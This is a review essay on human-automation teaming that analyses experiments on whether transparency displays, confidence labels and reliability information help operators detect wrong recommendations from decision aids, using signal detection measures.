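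The participants also had a lot of practice with errors. Each of them saw nine wrong recommendations in 24 missions, including three before changing to a second display. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, the aid's single error came after 18 correct diagnoses. Mercado's results are good evidence that a transparent display helps people who are already checking, but they are little evidence about whether it would make an operator start checking after months without an error.

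Experimenters make an aid fail so often because they need several wrong recommendations per person to calculate a correct rejection rate. If the aid were right 99% of the time, each person would need to complete about 300 missions with each display to encounter three errors. Later experiments used a somewhat more realistic aid that was right 75% of the time, and some found that fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with it.

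Testing whether people catch a first failure takes more participants. If the true catch rates were 55% and 81%, as with Mercado's basic and fullest displays, an experiment would need about 50 people per display to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The effect at a real first failure could easily be smaller, which would require many more people.

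## Detecting wrong advice versus agreeing with advice

In Mercado's experiment, people with the fullest display rejected far more of the wrong plans. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments on a similar task with a more reliable aid. In those experiments, people with fuller displays accepted more of the right advice, decided faster and trusted the aid more, but on average they caught no more of its errors.

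### How an operator could find an error

In the Australian task, a participant chooses one of two uninhabited vehicles to search an area. A map shows each vehicle's route. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. Percentage weights set how much each score matters on that mission. Symbols on the map show conditions such as rain, which score each one affects and by how much. A condition counts only if it lies on a vehicle's route. A program called the Recommender works out which vehicle is better and proposes it as Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or switches to Plan B, the other vehicle, and then learns which was right.

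*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the task in which the Recommender was right on 80% of missions and participants had about half a minute for each. With low transparency, the screen showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each score. With high transparency, it also marked the better vehicle on each score and showed the calculation as a bar graph. Each condition in the calculation appeared above its bar, with the number the Recommender had added or subtracted. When the Recommender left out a condition or got its size wrong, the graph contained the same mistake.

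Take an invented mission on which travel time carries 80% of the weight. Vehicle 1 has a time score of 30 and vehicle 2 has 34, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 8. Vehicle 2 is therefore the right choice, by 34 to 38. The Recommender has left out the rain and proposes vehicle 1. An operator with high transparency could catch the error like this:

1. Read the weights and see that travel time decides the mission.
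2. Follow vehicle 1's route on the map and find the rain symbol, which adds 8 to travel time.
3. Look at vehicle 1's time bar on the graph, which has no rain symbol and a score of 30.
4. Add the missing 8, compare 38 with 34, and choose Plan B.

If the Recommender had included the rain but added only 2, the symbol would be on the graph and the operator would have to notice the wrong number. Some mistakes are harmless. If the rain really added only 2, vehicle 1 would still win, 32 to 34, even with the rain missing from the graph. Tatasciore and colleagues put harmless mistakes into a tenth of the missions with right advice, so that rejecting every plan with a mistake would sometimes be wrong.

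An operator who skips the second step will find nothing wrong, because the display supports Plan A's wrong choice, vehicle 1. On the graph, vehicle 1 has the shorter bar and a green border, and the table beside it rates vehicle 1 as better. Only an operator who compares the graph with the map will see the error, and that operator could have worked out the answer from the map alone, so high transparency just saves them some arithmetic.

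### What happened to correct rejections

Bhaskara and colleagues used a closely related vehicle task in *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (2021). Greater transparency made participants agree with the aid more often, including when it was wrong, so they made fewer correct rejections.

Most later experiments found no change in correct rejections. In the first of two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, 73 students completed missions with low and high transparency in random order. The hit rate rose from 88% to 92% with high transparency. The correct rejection rate did not differ reliably and, if anything, was higher with low transparency. Response bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, meaning that students leaned more towards agreeing with the advice. In the second experiment, 88 students used each display in a separate block of missions. Hit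 rates rose again, decisions were faster, and correct rejection rates again stayed about the same.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments, including these two. On average, high transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity and made participants more inclined to agree with the advice, but it did not raise the correct rejection rate. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), for instance, that rate stayed at 72–73%.

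Sensitivity (d′) can rise even when operators catch no more wrong advice, because it also depends on the hit rate, which is the share of right advice they accept. Suppose the hit rate rises from 88% to 92% while the correct rejection rate stays at 70%. Then d′ rises from 1.70 to 1.93, and response bias (c) moves from −0.33 to −0.44. With the new sensitivity and the old bias, the operators would have accepted about 90% of the right advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice. The operators in this example therefore distinguish right from wrong advice a little better than before, but they have also become more inclined to accept advice, so they reject no more of the wrong advice.

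### When more agreement is still a gain

A defender of transparency can reply that this benefit is still worth having. At 80% reliability, the change in the example prevents about three needless rejections per 100 missions without letting more errors through. Across the pooled experiments, people with high transparency also decided faster and reported lower workload. The benefit may be greatest with a mediocre aid, whose correct advice people tend to reject too often, as Gegoff's group at the same university found in 2023.

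This reply is sound only if correct rejections hold steady, which can't be confirmed from overall accuracy. Even then, all the extra correct decisions come on missions where the aid was right. They add to the benefit automation already gives in normal operation but don't change the failure-recovery penalty.

### Giving people a reason to check

Higher financial stakes can make people check automated advice more often. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), some vehicle missions carried larger financial consequences than others. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but had to pay a penalty to use it. When more money was at stake, they used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported higher workload.

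Participants with greater transparency checked the calculator less and made equally accurate decisions, which Loft and colleagues count as a benefit. That is fair for the missions they tested. But replacing calculator checks with a display of the aid's reasoning looks less attractive if a missed error would be serious, because the display can repeat the aid's mistake, while the calculator's answer does not depend on the aid.

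The effect of stakes may not be reliable either. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, the same kind of incentive changed neither accuracy nor how often people asked for more information.

The two experiments mainly tested whether people would use a fuller display better if they had chosen to see it. Someone who asks for information presumably expects it to be useful, and so might read it more carefully. In the first experiment, participants looked at the mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then picked low or high transparency. In the second, they could click for the fuller display at any point. Participants chose the fuller display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared instantly and did not noticeably clutter the screen. Of the 161 participants across both experiments, 33 never chose it and 16 always did.

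Letting people choose the display did not improve correct rejections or sensitivity compared with either fixed display. In the first experiment, people mostly asked for the fuller display on missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the rest). This is a sensible way to save effort, but it is poor at catching errors because people chose before seeing the advice, and the Recommender can leave out the rain on a mission that looks easy.

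### Taking away the recommendation

Another possibility is that the recommendation itself discourages checking, because people who already have an answer see little point in studying the evidence. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this by separating the recommendation from the evidence. It divided 142 students into three groups. One got no additional information, the second got a graph of each vehicle's final scores, and the third got a graph that also showed the calculation. Every student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

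After each choice, the students with a graph also judged whether the graph was accurate. They were right on 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% of missions with them. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but it is too small to matter much to a designer.

It is more interesting that both figures are high. About a third of the graphs contained a mistake, so a student who called every graph accurate would have been right only about two thirds of the time. These students found most of the mistakes. They had up to a minute for each mission, had to answer the question every time, and learned afterwards whether they had been right. Under those conditions, ordinary students could check the system's calculations quite well, which suggests that people often miss such errors because they don't look for them. Gegoff and colleagues had no group that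 saw a graph without being asked the question, so they can't tell how much of the checking the question itself prompted.

Removing the recommendation did not improve performance overall. Students chose the right vehicle on 85% of missions without recommendations and 89% with them, and they were slightly faster with them. Students who had recommendations did better with a graph than without one, but the graph made no reliable difference for students working without recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that additional information helped only alongside a recommendation. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a direct test found no significant difference between the graph's effect with recommendations and its effect without them.

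### The convoy experiments

Effects on correct rejections were much larger in the experiments with RoboLeader, the program that suggested route changes for a convoy. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with 60 people each, 20 for each version of the display. Participants guided the convoy through three missions while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their command. RoboLeader suggested 18 detours in all, and six of them were wrong.

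Participants had to rely on messages from command to catch a wrong detour. For example, a map icon might mark dense fog ahead and RoboLeader would suggest going around it, even though command had already reported that the danger had passed. Each mission included 12 messages from command, two of which gave participants grounds to reject a detour. One group saw only the suggestion, the second also saw a reason, and the third saw the suggestion, the reason and the time of the report.

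In the second experiment, the map also showed dangers along the suggested detour, and RoboLeader's reasons were longer and explained how it had weighed each danger. The percentages below come from the average number of errors in each group. The last two columns are approximate because they apply the signal detection formulas to those averages.

| | Wrong detours rejected | Right detours accepted | d′ | c |
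|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | | |
| Suggestion only | 46% | 93% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| With reason | 81% | 91% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| With reason and time | 56% | 94% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | | |
| Suggestion only | 83% | 69% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| With reason | 85% | 68% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| With reason and time | 75% | 74% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

In the first experiment, adding the reason cut the average number of wrong detours accepted from 3.25 out of six to 1.14, with almost no drop in the number of right detours accepted. Adding the time as well brought the average back up to 2.65. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong detours, six had seen no reasons.

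The reason probably helped because people could use it to find the message that mattered. Someone who reads "dense fog" can check whether command has mentioned fog, without having to remember every message as they would if RoboLeader only suggested a detour. Similarly, Mercado's participants saw accurate facts on their display and had separate information that the agent lacked. In the Australian task, the displayed reasoning was itself wrong, and the evidence against it was a symbol and a number on a busy map. This may explain much of the difference in results, but the aids in the convoy and Mercado experiments were also less reliable. They were right only about two thirds of the time, so people had more cause to doubt them.

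Wright and colleagues interpret the return of wrong acceptances as complacency. They think people found the time of the report ambiguous and deferred to RoboLeader. A less damning explanation is possible, given the instructions. In the first experiment, all participants knew about the detour was that it was at least as safe as the original route, so accepting it was a reasonable choice for anyone in doubt. The time of a report could easily create doubt, because a person who remembered that command had cleared the road might wonder which report was newer.

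In the second experiment, the differences between the displays were not significant. Among people who saw only the suggestion, those in the second experiment, who had more information about the world, rejected 83% of wrong detours, compared with 46% in the first. But they also rejected far more of the right detours, and their sensitivity was almost the same. They were more willing to overrule RoboLeader but not much better at knowing when to do so. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments and the second task was more complicated. Still, it shows that a rise in correct rejections needs the same scrutiny as a rise in agreement, because either can come from a change in how readily people accept advice.

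### When the extra information can't reveal the error

In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis that Wickens co-supervised, Short (2026) varied whether the extra information could expose a wrong recommendation. Students decided whether a school should close for snow, following a rule to close it for six inches or more. Each student used a forecast that was right about the closure on either 70% or 90% of days. For ten days they saw the forecast alone, and for another ten they also saw the temperature, humidity, air pressure and whether the wind was carrying the storm towards the school.

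In the first experiment, with 208 students, the weather data always matched the forecast, so even a wrong forecast came with data that supported it. This might happen when the weather turns out differently than the data suggested. In the second, with 163 students, the data matched the actual snowfall, so a student who understood the data could see that a wrong forecast was a misreading of them.

In the first experiment, the supporting data made students trust each day's forecast more, although the data could not help them tell a right forecast from a wrong one. They followed the forecast about as often as before, and their decisions were slightly less accurate. In the second experiment, the data also raised trust, but students followed the forecast less often, mainly when it was the less reliable one. Their accuracy did not change.

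If people disagree more often and are right just as often, their extra disagreements must fall about equally on right and wrong forecasts. If they disagreed at random with a forecast that is right 70% of the time, they would reject right forecasts more than twice as often as wrong ones. So the students probably learned something from the data, but too little to improve their decisions. According to Short, several students found the data confusing, and the experiment gave them no rule for converting it into inches of snow.

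The accuracy results also have a flaw, because the days with and without weather data used different forecasts. Students were especially reluctant to follow a forecast of exactly six inches, the threshold. Two of the three six-inch forecasts were wrong on days without the data, compared with one of four on days with it. This reluctance therefore produced more correct answers without the data, which could explain some or all of the drop in accuracy in the first experiment and could have hidden a benefit from the data in the second.

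In both experiments, more than half of the students thought the forecasts with data were more accurate, although the two kinds were equally reliable. Short also found about four in five preferred having the data. A designer who relied on users' opinions would have kept the display in the first experiment, where it could not help anyone catch an error.

### Persuasion, overload or too little reason to look

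One explanation for these results is that reasons persuade people by making advice look better founded, whether or not it is. This fits the higher trust in both the Australian and the snowfall experiments, and the stronger lean towards agreeing in the Australian ones. But persuasion alone would lead people to accept more wrong advice along with the right advice, so it can't explain why their sensitivity improved in the pooled Australian experiments. In the first convoy experiment, the group that saw only the reason had the lowest trust scores of the three and caught the most errors. Seeing a reason may make people more critical if they can check it against something else, but mostly reassure them if they can't.

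Overload from fuller displays does not explain these experiments well. People with too much to read should slow down and report more workload, but in the pooled Australian results, Gegoff and colleagues found the opposite. Students with the more detailed graph took 15.7 seconds to reach a correct decision, compared with 19.9 seconds for those with the simpler graph, and they rated their workload lower. In the first convoy experiment, workload did not differ reliably between the displays, and the simulation paused while people decided. Displays with long passages of text might still overload people, particularly under time pressure.

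The remaining explanation is that people have too little reason to check the advice. Most advice is right, checking takes effort, and an unchecked error has little consequence for a participant. This would explain why people left the fuller display closed on more than half of missions, why they checked more when Loft and colleagues raised the stakes, and why they found most mistakes when they had to judge every graph. It doesn't explain why higher stakes made no difference to Tatasciore and colleagues' participants, and it can't fully account for the people in the life-support experiment who opened every relevant reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

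Of the three explanations, the best supported in the Australian task is that people had too little reason to look, though persuasion likely contributed. Decision speed can't show whether people checked less, because they might also decide faster by checking more efficiently. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes, or covering parts of the screen until people choose to uncover them. A simpler test would give everyone the same transparent display and require only half of them to judge its accuracy before deciding. If that half rejected much more of the wrong advice, the display was adequate and people had lacked a reason to use it. If the two halves did equally well, designers would have to look for the fault in the display.

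## Displaying the automation's confidence in each case

If people miss errors because they have too little reason to look for them, a designer could try using a confidence display to give them a reason at the right moment. The display shows the automation's estimate of how likely it is to be right in each case. It can be a percentage, a coloured bar or a phrase such as "fairly sure", which language models also use. An overall reliability figure, by contrast, is the same for every case.

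The argument for confidence displays is that people have limited attention. People who save effort by checking a random half of the recommendations will miss at least half of the errors. If the display marks the cases where an error is likely, they can find more errors with the same effort. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* adds that a confidence display might work best alongside a transparent one, since low confidence would show people when to check and the transparent display would give them the information to check. Reviewers still recommend combining the two. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, for instance, advises that explanations in medical systems come with a statement of uncertainty.

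### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence display is calibrated if the chances it gives are correct, so that the advice is right in nine out of ten cases marked 90%. It discriminates if the errors cluster in the low-confidence cases. These are separate properties. Suppose an aid chooses between two options and is right in 75 of 100 cases. Here are four displays it could have:

| What the operator sees | Where the 25 errors fall | Calibrated? |
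|---|---|---|
| "75%" in every case | Anywhere | Yes |
| "90%" in 50 cases, "60%" in 50 | 5 at "90%", 20 at "60%" | Yes |
| "100%" in 50 cases, "50%" in 50 | All 25 at "50%" | Yes |
| "80%" in 75 cases, "70%" in 25 | All 25 at "70%" | No |

The display that always reads 75% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to check. The last display is badly calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could catch every error. The display that reads either 100% or 50% is the most useful calibrated display possible for this aid. With only two options, an aid that is less than 50% confident in one should recommend the other, so a calibrated display never reads below 50%, and the aid's 25 errors must be spread across at least 50 cases.

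Even a display that separates more reliable advice from less reliable advice may not help a particular operator, because its value also depends on the operator's own skill. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* gives the usual rule, which is to rely on the automation if it tells the cases apart better than you do, and otherwise to do the task yourself. Under this rule, if the display's two labels correspond to 90% and 60% accuracy, someone who is right 55% of the time alone should follow all the advice, and someone who is right 95% of the time should ignore it all. Only people who are right between 60% and 90% of the time should treat the two labels differently. The rule is crude, because people can also combine the advice with their own judgement.

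### Pilots and icing

In the most encouraging experiment, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*). Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

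Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Fewer stalls and more reversals are better evidence than a rise in agreement, because they are what a designer would want from people recovering from an automation failure.

The display separated right advice from wrong unusually well, though. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Many pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice. This habit makes sense because that advice was wrong three times in four. But it required no checking, and pilots who followed it also rejected the advice that was right. If low-confidence advice had been right 60% of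 the time, the same habit would have discarded more right advice than wrong.

### Graded alarms

An alarm with several levels is a simple confidence display. Engineers often set ordinary alarms to go off at the slightest sign of trouble to avoid missing a fault, but people who hear too many false alarms begin to ignore the alarms. A graded alarm separates likely faults from possible ones.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this with 44 students running a simulated chemical plant. The students did some arithmetic to order chemicals while an automatic check passed or flagged 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container. The three versions of the system flagged the same number of containers, but one had a single alarm, another an alarm and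 a warning, and the third an alarm and two grades of warning.

The first row below gives the reported averages. The other two rows are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of alerts that students acted on or ignored at each level by the share of those alerts that were false or real.

| | Single alarm | Alarm and warning | Alarm and two warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts acted on, out of 68 | 38 | 28 | 29 |
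| Needless repairs | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Real faults ignored after an alert | 13 | 12 | 9 |

Students with the graded systems acted on every full alarm and ignored most of the weaker warnings. In an earlier experiment that Wiczorek and colleagues summarise, people likewise responded to 99% of full alarms and 31% of warnings, compared with about 70% of the alarms from a single-level system.

A false alert is wrong advice, so the graded systems did well by the measure used for decision aids. The estimates imply that students rejected about 44% of false alerts with the single alarm and 73% with one added warning. But in a plant, the more serious mistake is usually ignoring a real fault, and the number of missed faults did not fall significantly. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest reduction.

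The benefit of the extra levels is also uncertain. With two grades of warning, students acted on only one of the 34 weakest warnings and treated the other 33 as if the container had passed. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that a single alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well. The students also had no other information about the containers, so they could match their responses to the confidence levels but not investigate a doubtful alert.

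### A good rating that people didn't use

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), participants did have something to examine, a speckled image that they judged to contain either more orange or more blue. The difference was slight, as each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer a second before the image appeared. In two of the three experiments it also gave a rating, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that higher ratings meant the aid was more likely to be right.

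Working alone, participants were right about 84% of the time. With the aid they were right about 90% of the time, but the aid itself was right more often, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Displaying the aid's confidence rating made no detectable difference. With the aid, sensitivity rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments that displayed a rating, and by 0.55 in the one that didn't.

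Participants gained nothing from the confidence display, although it distinguished the aid's correct answers from its errors very well. The experimenters drew the ratings from known bell curves, so we can calculate how much information participants did not use. If the two colours were equally common, a rating of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, while a rating of 0.3 meant odds of only about 5 to 2. Ratings below 0.5 should have made up about 14% of cases and contained about two thirds of the aid's errors. Someone who followed the aid at ratings of 0.5 or above, and relied on the image otherwise, would have been right more than 95% of the time.

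The scale may have been the problem, because nobody told participants what a rating of 2.14 meant. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, therefore tested other formats, including likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and verbal descriptions. Performance was similar with all of them. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, also tested various confidence displays, using a program that recommended prescription drug plans. People with these displays did no better than people with none, and did not differ from them in trust.

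Bartlett and McCarley think people may have been saving themselves the effort of reading and remembering the rating. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests another explanation, that the experiments where graded information helped also gave people a second task. People with time to judge every image may see little need for advice on which ones to judge. This explanation fits the alarm experiments, but nobody has yet tested it by varying the second task and the confidence display together.

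### Confidence and transparency together

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft ran the most direct test, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In it, 131 students did the Australian uninhabited-vehicle task. Each completed 200 missions, half with low transparency and half with high, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The aid was right on 75% of missions.

For 67 of the students, each recommendation was also labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being correct, and the labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, each label appeared on 50 recommendations. Five of the "highly confident" recommendations were wrong, compared with 20 of the "somewhat confident" ones. Students could therefore concentrate on the "somewhat confident" half of the missions, which contained four fifths of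 the errors.

The table gives the averages for each combination. The last column is calculated from the first two, weighted for an aid that is right three quarters of the time.

| | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label, low transparency | .85 | .72 | 1.79 | −0.23 | 81.8% |
| No label, high transparency | .91 | .73 | 2.18 | −0.40 | 86.5% |
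| Label, low transparency | .87 | .72 | 1.83 | −0.27 | 83.3% |
| Label, high transparency | .91 | .73 | 2.13 | −0.39 | 86.5% |

The labels had no significant overall effect on anything Tatasciore and colleagues measured, including decision time, workload and trust. High transparency raised only the hit rate, as usual, with or without the labels.

The students had not ignored the labels, however. Their behaviour changed from one mission to the next:

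| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .87 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .74 | .64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time to a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

When the label was "somewhat confident", students rejected more of the advice, both right and wrong. They also took nearly two seconds longer and reported slightly more workload, so they may have looked harder. But the label mainly changed how willing they were to agree, and did not significantly improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Across all the missions, the gain on one half roughly cancelled the loss on the other.

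More disappointingly, high transparency didn't change this pattern. On missions with a low-confidence label, students with high transparency could also see a graph of the aid's calculation, yet they rejected 75% of the wrong advice, compared with 74% with low transparency. This is evidence against the idea that telling people when to check is enough for them to catch errors, at least in this task. Students still had to compare the graph with symbols on a busy map to find the error, and the label didn't make that easier.

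### How much the labels could have helped

The students' unaided accuracy shows how much they could have gained from the labels. On 20 practice missions without the aid, they were right about 83% of the time. That is between 60% and 90%, so the usual rule has them follow the highly confident advice and decide for themselves on the rest:

.5 × .90 + .5 × .83 = .865

They would have been right on 86.5% of missions. Doing everything alone would have given 83%, and copying the aid 75%. The reported hit and correct rejection rates imply that students were actually right on about 85% of missions with labels and 84% without, so perfect use of this rule would have added only about two percentage points. With high transparency, students reached 86.5% whether or not they had labels.

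The comparison is only illustrative, because the students were beginners during practice and probably improved over the next 200 missions. Tatasciore and colleagues also assigned the confidence labels at random among the right recommendations and among the wrong ones, so the low-confidence missions were not systematically harder for people. In real work, cases where an aid has low confidence will often be hard for the operator too. If unaided accuracy on those cases fell to 70%, the rule would give only 80%.

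Following the rule would also have let more errors through. Every 100 missions included 25 wrong recommendations, five of them made with high confidence. An operator following the rule would accept those five and, if right on 83% of the other missions, about 3.4 of the remaining 20. That makes 8.4 wrong recommendations accepted, compared with about seven for the students who had labels. The correct rejection rate would be 66% instead of 72%. The rule is more accurate overall only because it avoids about three needless rejections.

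### Why confident errors are the hard case

A confident error is wrong advice that the automation presents with high confidence. The students rejected 64% of confident errors and 74% of other errors. There were only ten confident errors in 200 missions, so the students had little reason to expect them.

Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* lets us compare confident errors with having no automation. In their experiment, 41 undergraduates looked at simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether a target was present. On some trials an aid then reported a target with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence, and on others there was no aid. The percentages were accurate. The table shows how often people reported a target when there wasn't one.

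| | Clear images | Poor images |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 36% | 57% |
| Aid 25% confident | 26% | 41% |
| Aid 50% confident | 40% | 58% |
| Aid 75% confident | 63% | 81% |

When the aid gave a wrong report with low confidence, people made fewer errors than without the aid. When it gave a wrong report with 75% confidence, they were much more likely to be wrong than if they had worked alone, so even a calibrated display produced a failure-recovery penalty. Describing the aid as an expert system seemed to increase the penalty. On poor images, people accepted 87% of the confident errors from the "expert" and 74% of those from an aid described as obsolete, although this difference just missed statistical significance.

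People who accept confident errors aren't necessarily being careless. If advice is right nine times in ten, the most accurate policy is to accept nearly all of it, including when your own impression is somewhat against it. Signal detection theory gives the response bias that produces the most correct decisions:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the chance that the advice is right and ln is the natural logarithm. For the highly confident missions, p is .90 and d′ is 1.80, so the best value of c is −1.22, but the students averaged −0.53. With a c of −1.22, they would have been right on about 92% of these missions instead of 88%, but would have caught only about 37% of the confident errors instead of 64%. They caught more errors because they trusted the label less than accuracy alone would justify. Bartlett and McCarley's participants were similarly cautious, moving only about half as far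 towards the aid's answer as would have been best.

Training people to make better use of the confidence labels could therefore cause them to miss more of the errors the automation makes when its confidence is high. If such an error might sink a ship, it would be better to tell people to stay a little suspicious of high-confidence cases. But they would then have to keep checking cases that are nearly always fine, which is the work the display was meant to spare them.

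Real aids may show high confidence in more of their errors than the experiments suggest. Tatasciore and colleagues knew which recommendations were wrong when they assigned the confidence labels, and they gave low confidence to 80% of the wrong ones. A working aid has to estimate its confidence from the same information as its recommendation. If it overlooks rain on a vehicle's route, its confidence will probably be as high as it would be in dry weather. The same applies if the software treats a faulty sensor as sound. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that confidence information becomes a problem when the automation has missed something or lacks access to it.

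A confidence display is therefore most useful for difficulties that the automation can detect, such as a blurred image or two options with nearly equal scores. It is least useful when the automation's model of the situation is wrong, which is when the operator most needs a warning. To catch those errors, people need a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the automation's estimate, such as a report from someone at the scene or knowledge of the conditions in which the automation tends to fail.

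## Showing where the automation is reliable and where it is not

Most automation has context-dependent reliability, meaning it works better in some identifiable conditions than in others. A radar that tracks the car ahead on a dry day may lose it in heavy rain, and a steering system that follows lane markings has nothing to follow where the paint has worn away. Knowing which conditions make the automation less reliable may help an operator catch even errors it makes with high confidence.

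Designers can tell people how reliable the automation is in more or less detail. The least detailed option is an overall figure, such as "right 90% of the time". A rule such as "don't rely on it in fog" is more useful because it identifies conditions in which the automation is weak. A live display shows how close the automation currently is to its limits, for example how much of its braking power a cruise control is using. More detail isn't always safer, though. A live display usually relies on the automation's own sensors and can fail along with them, whereas people can apply a rule about fog by looking out of the window.

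### What an average hides

Suppose an aid is right in 98% of cases in clear weather and 60% in fog, and about four cases in five occur in clear weather:

| | Cases | Errors | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 750 | 15 | 98% |
| Fog | 200 | 80 | 60% |
| All cases | 950 | 95 | 90% |

The 90% average is correct overall, but it understates reliability in clear weather and greatly overstates it in fog. An operator with time to check 200 cases would find about 20 of the 95 errors by checking at random, and 80 by checking the cases in fog.

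The rule also helps people decide when to do the work themselves. An operator who is right 85% of the time in any weather would be right in 855 cases if they accepted all the advice. If they ignored it only in fog, they would be right in 905 cases: 735 by following the advice in other weather and 170 by using their own judgment in fog.

The average also changes with the weather. If the same aid were used where half of the cases occur in fog, its average reliability would be 79%.

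People don't seem to match their attention to differences in reliability very well. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, a 2019 experiment, 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that they spread their attention fairly evenly, although the least reliable display needed the most watching. They detected failures at about the same rate on each display.

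Experimenters can also hide differences in reliability by making automation fail at arbitrary moments. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, focused on reliability that depends on context. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, cite that work when they suggest that experiments on cruise control disagree because some exposed drivers to failures regardless of the conditions in which they would really occur. Drivers then have no pattern to learn.

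### Knowing that an aid is good overall

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested how people use a more reliable and a less reliable aid. They used the Australian vehicle task with 193 people in four groups. The Recommender was 65% reliable for two groups and 90% reliable for the other two. The experimenters didn't give participants these figures. They warned the 65% groups that errors might be "relatively common", and told the 90% groups that the aid was "highly reliable" but not perfect. Everyone learned what kinds of mistake to expect, but not when they were likely.

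At each level of reliability, one group saw a graph of the vehicles' final scores and the other also saw how the Recommender had calculated them. Each person completed 120 missions. In each one, they had up to a minute to choose a vehicle and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A hit required both answers to be right, which is stricter than the usual definition.

With the simpler graph, the hit rate was lower for the less reliable aid, but reliability made no significant difference when the calculation was on the screen. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency stopped people from rejecting good advice merely because the aid was often wrong. That is plausible, and the result held on the 90 missions that were identical for all groups. But the strict definition of a hit makes the result slightly harder to interpret, because someone who accepted the right plan but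 misjudged the information also failed to score a hit.

The graph that showed the calculation didn't help people catch the better aid's errors. People who saw it rejected 65% of the wrong plans from the 90% reliable aid, and people who saw the simpler graph rejected 67%. Those who saw the calculation rejected more of the wrong plans (76%) when the aid was only 65% reliable. But it is doubtful that the calculation made people more sensitive to the aid's reliability, because the direct test of that was not significant.

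This result suggests that making people look for errors does not ensure they find them. Participants had to judge the aid's information on every mission, yet they missed a third of the better aid's wrong plans. At most 12 of the 120 missions with that aid contained a mistake, so answering "accurate" may have become a habit.

The better aid probably still led people to accept fewer errors in total, because it made far fewer errors, even though people were less careful with it. If every mistake had produced a wrong plan, people with the fuller graph would have accepted about eight wrong plans per 100 missions from the 65% aid and between three and four from the 90% aid. The experiment can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of experience, because the groups who were told that the aid was highly reliable also found it to be reliable when they used it.

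### Naming the weak conditions

An aid can also show the conditions that affect its reliability. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, Rovira and colleagues (2014) had 17 people reassign military surveillance assets at short notice. They compared working by hand, using an aid that was right 80% of the time, and using the same kind of aid with this contextual information added. Correct advice improved surveillance coverage over manual work. Wrong advice reduced performance, but less so when the aid showed the contextual information.

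The experiment was small, though, and the aid erred often enough to give participants reason to be wary.

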